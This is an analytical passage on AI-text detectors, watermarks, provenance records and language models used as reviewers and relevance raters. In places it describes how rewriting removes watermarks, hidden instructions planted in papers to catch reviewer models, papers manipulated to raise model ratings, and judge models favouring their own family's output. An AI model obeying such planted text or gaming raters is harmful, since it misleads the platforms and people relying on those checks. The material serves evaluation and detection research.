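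The AI posts had a tidier structure than the human ones. They more often stated their thesis before the first section, contrasted a modern approach with an outdated one, and explained things in a confident institutional voice. The largest difference was in how often posts closed by restating the thesis, which was 65 percentage points more common among AI posts. Human posts were more likely to mention specific dates and to be shorter than 800 words. They also varied more, and accounted for 146 of the 148 posts with the most unusual structures. Nine features were enough for a score of 90.1.

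Despite its high score, the structural classifier wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human posts in the unedited test set, a false positive rate of 6.9%, while missing only 9 AI posts. On a platform where 1% of posts were AI-written, only about one flag in eight would be correct. A stricter threshold might remove many of the false flags because, as Madler notes, the classifier ranked the posts almost perfectly.

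Madler's claims cover only posts that one of the five models wrote in a single pass, with or without rewording by the same model. The test did not include posts that people edited or co-wrote, or posts reworded with other tools. The human posts date from 2022 or earlier and the AI posts from August 2026, so some differences could reflect changing habits, although a human post's structure did not predict when it appeared. The models also worked from a short brief, while the original authors knew the business. Madler runs Sitefire, which sells a product for making companies more visible in AI search.

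### Why detectors lose accuracy

Detectors become less accurate when new texts differ from those their developers used to train them or set their thresholds. This can happen even when no one is trying to evade detection, though people call it an arms race. In Saha and colleagues' test, Fast-DetectGPT caught every review that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote from basic prompts. With more varied prompts and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught about 70%, even though none of the models was set up to evade detection.

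The false positive rate on human reviews stayed at 0.2%, because the human reviews had not changed. New models therefore mainly cause detectors to miss AI text, while changes in how people write can cause false accusations. Karr and colleagues found signs of such a change, or of hidden AI use. Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013–2015 but 15% of those from 2023–2025, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or Pangram may detect AI edits more readily in theology, as it did when Karr and colleagues had a model refine the abstracts. A simple bias against theological prose cannot explain the gap between fields, since Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts.

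Very high laboratory scores often come from testing detectors on texts that closely match their training texts. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports 99.61% accuracy in detecting AI-written peer reviews. Its 5,772 human reviews all came from conferences in 2016 and 2017, and its 2,000 AI reviews came from three models. The test reviews came from the same shuffled pool as the training reviews. Saha and colleagues instead left one model at a time out of training, and found that their classifiers did not generalise to text from the missing model.

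Mixed authorship also makes texts less like the detectors' training data. Saha and colleagues cite usage data showing that in nearly two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to change text they supplied. Deliberate disguise has the same effect, and detection results for disguised texts vary widely. Pangram caught nearly all of them in Jabarian and Imas's test, labelled 93% as AI or mixed in Saha and colleagues' test, and missed more than 96% in Karr and colleagues' test.

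Developers retrain their detectors on newer texts, so a published error rate may describe a version they have already replaced. Saha and colleagues tested Pangram 3.0, Karr and colleagues tested 3.2, and Desai and colleagues reported results for 4.1. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

### Are detectors good enough to use?

The best commercial detectors are good enough for many purposes when each text is either wholly human or wholly AI-written. Several independent tests found false positive rates at or near zero and recall above 95%. Skilled readers can do as well, but not at scale. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five frequent users misjudged only one of 300 articles, but each article needed five readers. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee at 2.3 cents per passage, or 0.16 cents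 for short ones, so checking a million short posts would cost about $1,600. A platform can use such a detector to estimate how much AI text it receives or to choose which items people should read first, since a mistake then leads only to a second look. Some machine-learning conferences have gone further and used Pangram in deciding which papers to reject.

The main objection to detectors is that they can flag people who use AI as the rules allow. When Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash refine the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. They argue that honest writers who use AI for editing face a greater risk of punishment than cheats who disguise their text, and that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

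Their figures overstate the risk for someone who uses a model only to correct grammar. They told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which let it rewrite freely. Saha and colleagues told models to preserve the content and discarded reviews that grew by more than a quarter. Counting only texts labelled AI, not those labelled mixed, they found that Pangram wrongly flagged 3.1% of polished reviews and GPTZero 3.4%. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 to 5.5% for those polished by a Qwen model.

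Even 3% is too high for automatic penalties. The conference NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, and if every reviewer had polished their text with AI, a 3% rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations. Under a complete ban on AI, those flags would be correct, but Pangram labelled about 75% of polished reviews as human, so it would miss most violations. Treating mixed labels as violations catches more of them but also produces more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that counting mixed labels as AI and accepting low-confidence results together raised GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT about tenfold. Detectors can therefore help enforce a rule against submitting wholly AI-written text, but not a rule about how much AI help is acceptable.

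### From the laboratory to a platform

The designers of a test choose its base rate, the share of texts that are AI-written. That share was half for each model in Jabarian and Imas's test and five-sixths in *SlopShape*, so accuracy and F1 scores from such tests do not show what share of a platform's flags would be correct. Designers also choose how heavily the texts are edited, while platforms seldom know how much editing a text has had. Designers may also leave out difficult material. Pangram 4.1's documentation excludes AI translations and reference lists from its intended use, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026).

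Detectors can disagree much more on real articles than laboratory results suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Pangram staff, ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. If Pangram was right about all 500, GPTZero's recall was 78%, well below the 96% or more it reached on everyday genres and peer reviews. If GPTZero was right about the 108, more than a fifth of Pangram's flags were wrong. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector made the mistakes.

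Laboratory tests also leave out the incentive to evade a detector. They use a fixed sample of AI texts, whereas spammers can drop what a platform blocks and produce more of what it accepts. Recall can therefore fall even if the detector and the language models stay the same.

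## Watermarks and provenance records

AI-text detectors infer a text's origin from the way it reads. A company that runs a language model can make this easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that its own software can recognise later. (Some conference organisers also use "watermark" for the hidden-instruction test, in which unseen text in a paper causes a language model's output to show that a reviewer used it.) Images and other files can also carry a provenance record, signed data about the file's origin and edits.

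### Counting green words

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. It picks each one at random from its vocabulary, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a watermark that changes this step:

1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
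2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, and the model picks its next token from the adjusted probabilities.
4. The process starts again for the following token, with a new split.

Anyone who has the key can recreate the lists for a finished text and count its green tokens, without access to the model. People who don't know the lists will pick green tokens only as often as chance dictates. If T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the score is:

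z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With 200 tokens and lists of equal size, the expected count is 100 green tokens, give or take about 7. A text with 130 green tokens has z = 30/7.07, or about 4.24. An unmarked text has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring that high, so a platform that checked ten million human documents of this length would get roughly 110 false alarms.

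This false positive rate is calculated mathematically, not estimated from tests on human writing as an ordinary detector's is, so it should not depend on style. Someone who writes plain English as a second language is no more likely than a novelist to use green tokens. Repetition is an exception, because a repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time, and a repetitive human text could by chance contain enough green tokens to be flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

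They tested the method on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with a threshold of z = 4. Marked passages contained about 160 green tokens on average, and the checker detected 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed had very predictable wording, often because they were near copies of text the model had memorised. When they excluded the most predictable quarter of the passages, the checker detected all the rest.

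### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Favouring green tokens changes what the model writes slightly. Google's SynthID-Text, which the company has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, has a mode that avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how it works. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a random-looking number, then runs a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. The overall winner becomes the next token. The checker recalculates the numbers for every token in a text, and in marked text their average is unusually high.

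An example shows why this doesn't change how often the model uses each word. Suppose the model would write "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40%, and the tournament has two candidates. Both are "big" 36% of the time. In another 48% of cases the candidates differ, and "big" wins half of those, because neither word tends to get higher numbers over many contexts. "Big" therefore comes out 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as without a watermark. More rounds give a stronger signal, and the published default is 30, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). SynthID-Text also has a mode that makes the signal easier to detect but follows the model's probabilities less closely.

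Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked responses and others unwatermarked ones. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which describes a version of the same method. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test itself, published only aggregate results and used a mode that, by design, cannot change average quality. The test therefore mostly checked that the system worked as intended at scale.

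Nemecek and colleagues ran their own comparison with Google's open-source code and two downloadable models. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark, then a second unwatermarked set from a different random starting point. The watermark changed the prose no more than the new starting point did. On 364 programming problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote correct programs 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so 60.7% of the time with it and 63.8% without it. A three-point loss on one of two models gives only limited support to many users' complaint that watermarks would ruin generated code.

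### How much text a watermark needs

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of tokens are green, as in the worked example, z is about 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens. A 50-token comment would have a z-score of 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach by chance. An 800-token article would have a z-score of 8.5, which practically no unmarked text would reach by chance.

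Predictable text carries less of a watermark signal because the model has fewer real choices. The boost in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test multiplied the odds of a green token by about 7.4. Where green and red were equally likely, that raised the chance of a green token from 50% to 88%. But if a single red token had a probability of 99%, the model would still write it at least 93% of the time. In a SynthID-Text tournament, nearly all the candidates would be that token, so the key would have almost no effect on the result. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Computer code, arithmetic and short factual answers contain many such cases.

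OpenAI introduced a third design, textGrain, in October 2026. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it combines random green lists with an idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged but tends to give identical answers to identical prompts. textGrain's answers vary more, but its watermark is harder to detect. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test results. The table compares them with results for green lists from Kirchenbauer and colleagues and for SynthID-Text from Nemecek and colleagues.

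| Watermark | Test material | False positive rate | Recall at 200 tokens | Recall at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | News-style text | 0.003% | 98% | – |
| SynthID-Text | Answers to open questions | 1% | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain | Psychology | 1% | about 80% | about 95% |

Each test used different models and texts, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. The green-list test used a boost that distorts the output and an old model whose word choices were probably less predictable than a modern chatbot's. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple scoring rule with default settings, and the versions companies run may do better. Their checker did little better than guessing on code, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57. OpenAI likewise found much lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology.

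Even so, neither of the newer watermarks did as well on these passages as the best commercial detectors have done on unedited AI text. The 1% false positive rate is also far above the 1 in 90,000 in the worked example. At 1%, ten million human documents would produce 100,000 false alarms, and a stricter threshold would lower recall further.

A platform could pool the results for an account's posts, as with ordinary detectors, since sixteen watermarked comments of 50 tokens contain about as much evidence as one 800-token article. It would need each post's score, but *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that Google's own detection services returned only a yes-or-no verdict.

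### Signed records for files

A watermark stays with the words when someone copies them, whereas a provenance record is a separate note attached to a file. The most widely used standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and AI companies, camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software use it. The program that creates a file writes a statement of what it did, adds a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents and signs the result with a private key. Another program can then check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match if someone has altered the contents without adding a new signed entry.

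A valid provenance record is strong evidence of a file's origin because forging one requires a signing key that other programs trust. Checking the record involves no threshold or statistics. The record doesn't show whether a picture is truthful or worth looking at, and it doesn't always identify the original creator. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that a file can carry a Claude record even if someone only asked Claude to convert it.

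A missing record proves nothing, because many cameras and programs never create one and ordinary handling, such as converting a file to another format, can remove it. Text in a web form has no file to carry a record, so C2PA is of little use for comments, product reviews or most web pages. For pictures, OpenAI has used SynthID watermarks alongside C2PA records since May 2026, according to Rijo. The watermark may remain if the record is lost. Nemecek and colleagues warn that the two can contradict each other after someone edits a file.

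### Generators without marks

Watermarks identify only the output of companies that add them, and for several years they were missing from the tools that bulk producers were most likely to use. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports a test that found no SynthID-Text watermark in a Gemini model available to developers through Google's programming interface. This agreed with Google's statement that it marked text only on the Gemini website and app. Someone generating thousands of pages would normally use the programming interface, because copying them one at a time from a chat window takes much longer.

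Coverage has since improved unevenly. By December 2026, Anthropic was marking text from its current models worldwide, including text that customers generate through its API or through cloud companies. OpenAI took a narrower approach, announcing in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union within weeks. Its API adds a watermark only if the customer switches it on, which a spammer has no reason to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

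Makers of openly downloadable models can't ensure that the output is watermarked, because whoever runs such a model controls the software that picks its words. Some companies also don't watermark their models' output. A platform that finds no watermark in an article therefore can't tell whether a person wrote it, an unmarked model wrote it, or the text is too short or predictable to carry a signal.

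Text that does carry a mark is also awkward to check, because each company has its own scheme and keys and no shared detector exists. A platform would have to submit every text to every company. If ten detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and erred independently, a human-written text would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged by at least one. The platform also may not get access to the detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. Neither company names search engines, app stores or booksellers among the intended users, although Anthropic plans to widen access.

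A European Commission (2026) study called existing text-marking techniques promising. It assessed them partly on how easily outsiders can verify a mark and whether one system could detect every provider's marks. Current arrangements are weak by both criteria. Outsiders also know little about error rates in practice. In August, The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had published no error rates for its watermark.

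Correctly detecting a watermark may not show that a text is spam. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, while light proofreading leaves little or no signal. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers could get their own announcements marked as AI-made by asking Claude to tidy them up.

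### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the output detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers that fail to comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

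The Commission published the voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to help companies show that they comply with the law. Nemecek and colleagues report about 190 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Under the code, marks should be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with one another "as far as technically feasible", a qualification that leaves room for marks that work poorly on short or predictable text.

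Article 50 also requires visible labels, but only in certain cases. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that this text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A site full of machine-written recipes or product comparisons would probably need no visible label, even though the company whose model wrote them has to embed a hidden mark.

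California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week of August 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them, but it does not cover text. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will also require large online platforms to check what users upload for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove that data.

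China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put hidden labels in the metadata of the files they generate and visible labels on many kinds of output. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and tell users when it identifies an item as AI-made. The European code has one section for companies that provide AI systems and one for those that use them, but none for platforms that only host the results.

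Platforms do not necessarily read the marks that files carry. Gao and colleagues' survey of written policies does not show how many uploaded files keep their provenance records or how many of those records platforms act on. Google Search has announced no change in response to the European code, according to the marketing agency Seer Interactive's *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*.

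### Careless users and the burden of proof

Anthropic says that light editing will probably leave some of its watermark in place but that a complete rewrite will remove it. The Next Web concluded that Claude's watermark catches honest users but misses people who deliberately evade it. Zhang and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2023. As Nemecek and colleagues summarise it, an attacker who can judge the quality of outputs and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves quality.

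There is a reasonable case for marking AI text by default, because much mass-produced material is submitted carelessly. People who paste a chatbot's answer straight into a submission form will leave the mark in, and anyone who wants to remove it has to do extra work on every item. But the benefit may not last. Suitable software makes removal easy, and spammers have more reason to remove marks if a platform visibly punishes marked text than if it uses the marks only for estimates or to decide what to read first.

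Another reply is that a watermark shifts the burden of explanation to the author. An author who claims to have used no AI would have to explain a pattern that occurs by chance in one of every 90,000 texts. This is a fair reason to question the author, but a platform that checks millions of documents will also question some people who used no AI and whose text matched by chance. Others will have a good explanation, such as having translated their own draft with Claude.

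Once enough cameras sign their pictures, a newspaper could reasonably ask a contributor for a photograph's provenance record and examine the photograph more closely if there is none. This approach doesn't work for text, because text that a person typed carries no watermark and a checker can't distinguish it from the output of an unmarked model. A platform that treated missing watermarks as suspicious would therefore suspect every honest writer.

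## Language models as quality raters

Detectors, watermarks and provenance records can at best establish where a text came from. Large language models can rate the quality of a whole paper or web page, which is closer to what a platform facing AI spam needs to know. Researchers have tested them extensively on reviewing scientific papers and labelling search results.

A model can give honest authors useful criticism and still give higher ratings to authors who write to raise their scores. Most tests so far have involved honest authors.

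### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times the previous year's number. Some reviewers in the field were already using AI against the rules, but AAAI's organisers decided to use it openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones.

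The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Senior committee members could consult them when choosing which papers to advance, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to them. The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and finished the reviews in under a day. It cost less than $1 a paper, or under $23,000 in all, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

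Asking a model for a review in a single step tends to produce a poor one, so the system examined each paper in five stages:

1. **Story:** whether the paper addresses a real gap in earlier work and its evidence supports its main claims.
2. **Presentation:** whether a researcher could easily follow it.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate. The model could run code to check them.
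4. **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right, again with code if needed.
5. **Significance:** how the paper compares with related published work, which the model looked for on the web.

The model then combined its findings into a draft review. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations, then revised the draft. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Among 1,356 citations in 100 sampled reviews, Biswas and colleagues found no invented references, a common fault in AI writing, and only one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

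### What authors and reviewers thought

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The table shows the five largest leads and the three criteria on which AI reviews were rated worse.

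| Criterion | AI reviews' lead over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of their own | −0.22 |
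| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

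The survey was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer it. Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, which can cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because only the human reviews came with a score that could get a paper rejected. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions.

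### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They had GPT-5.4 insert 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. A language model then judged whether each review had identified the planted error. For comparison, they had a model review the same papers from a single prompt.

| Type of error | Number planted | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
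|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages helped, but the final review left out some of the findings. The significance stage alone caught 53% of the significance errors, more than appeared in the final review.

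The 64% figure is hard to interpret because many of the planted errors were trivial. When two people checked a sample of 35, they agreed that only 22 were faults a reviewer should raise. They accepted three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors, the two types that the system caught least often. Some of its misses may therefore have been reasonable. The benchmark also measures only recall, so it does not count unfounded complaints. These matter because survey respondents thought AI reviews made more technical errors than human ones.

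All the test papers had passed peer review before the errors were added. The benchmark therefore measures how well the system finds a specific fault in a sound paper, not how well it recognises a fluent, consistent paper that contributes nothing. To catch AI spam, a rater would need the judgement of novelty and importance that respondents found weakest.

### When models give scores

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used language models to screen papers before human review. It required every paper to have an AI system as first author. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers averaging at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers considered both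 sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

The organisers had adjusted the models' shared instructions so that their scores would track human scores on papers from an earlier conference. Even so, the models graded very differently.

| Model | Average score, all submissions | Average gap from the human score, finalists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

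Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their favourable results. The experts read only papers that the models had rated highly, which probably explains part of the gaps between their judgements and the models'. No expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the conference doesn't show how many good papers the models rejected.

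Li, Xiong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 2026) avoided this selection problem by using 898 papers that already had human ratings, including many that the conferences had rejected. They had 12 models rate the papers on 10-point scales. Most models were more generous than the human reviewers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous, with average ratings 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human averages, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 was about half a point harsher than the human reviewers on two of the three sets of papers.

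With differences this large, a platform cannot keep the same threshold when it changes models. Llama gave at least 8 points to 97% of the papers from one conference, while GPT-5.4-mini gave 8 points to none of them. The conference had accepted roughly three-quarters of those papers, so a threshold of 8 would suit neither model. Li and colleagues also found that models overrate weaker papers in particular, which makes good and bad papers harder to tell apart. Simply raising the threshold would therefore not be enough to correct for a generous model.

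The models also criticised different things from human reviewers. Nearly all of them devoted less of their criticism to unclear writing, by as much as 20 percentage points, and several devoted more to whether others could reproduce the work. Their reviews were longer, averaging 194 to 516 words against 155 for people. Disagreement with one human reviewer does not prove a model wrong. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 30–39%, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlap. Some models gave much higher ratings to papers that the researchers had manipulated to influence them, although the GPT-5 family mostly resisted.

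### Labels for search results

Search companies train and test their search engines with relevance labels, which are ratings of how useful a result is for a particular query. They have traditionally paid people, such as Google's quality raters, to produce these labels. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft began using language models for most of its offline tests of Bing in late 2022.

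Microsoft collected judgements from people who had run a search themselves and knew what they wanted. It turned these judgements into about 2.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse result, then chose the model and instructions whose labels best matched the searchers' preferences. The table compares each kind of labeller with Microsoft's typical crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay.

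| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times as much |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times as much |
| GPT-4 | +28% | one-twentieth |

GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than employees at 1/160 of the cost. Retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's labels produced roughly six months' worth of normal improvement in one step. But the quality of the labels depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. In a separate test on public data, Thomas and colleagues tried 42 paraphrases of the same instructions, and agreement with human labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa. Without the searchers' own judgements, Microsoft would have had no sound way to choose among differently worded instructions.

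### Testing a system with its own labels

Suppose a company trains its search engine to rank results higher when a model labels them relevant, then uses the same model to grade the engine. The grade will be high even if the model's labels are poor. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised this problem early on, along with the question of why anyone with a good automated judge would not use it to produce the ranking.

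Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, measured the effect with data from TREC, an annual event at which research teams submit search systems for comparison. The organisers had concluded that a model's labels could replace human ones, because both put the 75 submitted systems in nearly the same order. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.89, but among the 15 best systems it was only 0.56. One system that its makers had designed to score well on the model's labels came fifth by those labels and 28th by human ones.

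Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using the model to put its results in their final order. Search results improved by human standards, but the model was no longer a good way to evaluate the systems. Among the 60 best systems, tau fell to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the model's labels and the human labels put seven of the ten possible pairs in opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the model's labels but only 0.68–0.72 by human labels. The human labels covered just 27 queries, so the result for the top five is imprecise, but the inflated scores are too large to be explained by sampling error.

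Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared rankings by several language models with rankings built from human labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored a ranking by its smaller relative, Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 0.947 and the best possible ranking by human labels at 0.864. Scored by human labels, the same rankings got 0.747 and 0.892. The judge also preferred rankings by models outside the Gemini family. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ranking models as judges and found that they tended to rate their own rankings highest, followed by those of models in the same family.

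The models may be right and the human labels wrong. A ranking built from human labels will always score best against those labels, and *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* notes that human labels cannot show when a model has become the better judge. This could explain part of Balog and colleagues' result, but it cannot justify the scores above 0.95 in Clarke and Dietz's simulation, because systems that sort results by a model's labels will score well on those labels even if the labels are bad.

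More recent studies suggest the problem is avoidable. Checking a claim against a document leaves less room for taste than rating quality does. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for grading AI-written reports, resisted circularity when its judge checked the reports against source documents and came from a different model family. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models answered questions from sources containing planted contradictions, and judges compared the answers with the original sources. The study found no robust sign that judges broadly missed errors in their own model's answers.

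Human and automatic labels also agreed better at the top of the TREC rankings in 2025. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, used labels from several models together. On the main measure, human and automatic labels picked the same two best systems out of 46, in the same order, and agreed on four of the top five. They agreed less well on individual queries. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) also found errors in individual labels. The model matched the human label 73.7% of the time and came within one point 91.7% of the time. Such errors partly cancel out when averaged over many queries, but averaging does not help an author whose single item gets the wrong label.

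The most convincing answer to the circularity objection is to use model-made labels for training and something else for the final test. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple did this for App Store search. Apple trained a small model on human judgements and used it to label millions of pairs of queries and apps. The small model had an F1 score of 0.80 out of 1, while a model ten times its size without that training scored 0.38. Apple then trained the search ranking on the new labels and tested it on separate human judgements, where it improved very slightly. In a worldwide trial with real users, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24% relative to the old ranking. The gain is small, but it was measured from users' behaviour, so the labelling model could not have inflated it.

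### Do models prefer machine-written text?

If automated raters favour prose written by other models, AI spam has an advantage even when no one tries to manipulate the raters. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products and scientific papers. The models mostly chose the descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Balog and colleagues found no such preference when a model judged relevance. They took 4,000 pairs of queries and documents, had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro label both versions. The rewritten documents received slightly more low labels than the originals. Rewriting every document in a ranking also did not significantly change its score, which went from 0.883 to 0.868 on one set of queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on another.

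The two studies tested different kinds of judgment. Polished prose can make a product sound more attractive, but it should not change whether a document answers a query. AI spam may therefore gain more of an advantage when a platform asks its rater to pick the better text than when it asks whether a text answers a question. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Agents4Science could have provided newer evidence, since GPT, Gemini and Claude models both wrote and scored papers there, but Bianchi and colleagues did not report whether each model favoured its own family's work.

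### Authors who write for the rater

Few of these tests gave authors a reason to please the model, and fewer still could have revealed whether doing so worked.

| Test | Did anyone try, or have reason, to please the model? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 pilot | Little reason, as its reviews gave no scores | Opinions of authors and committee members |
| Planted errors | No | Known errors |
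| Agents4Science | Yes, its scores chose the finalists | Human experts, for finalists only |
| *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* | Only in the test with manipulated papers | Human ratings and the unaltered papers |
| App Store trial | Little reason, as the labels were new | Users' downloads |
| Clarke and Dietz's simulation | Yes, every system used the model's labels | Human labels |

The AAAI-26 pilot therefore supports using AI reviews to help honest authors and busy committees, but it does not show that a conference could safely let the same system decide which papers to accept. The organisers kept the exact prompts secret to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to them, and some survey respondents worried that authors would start writing for the AI's preferences.

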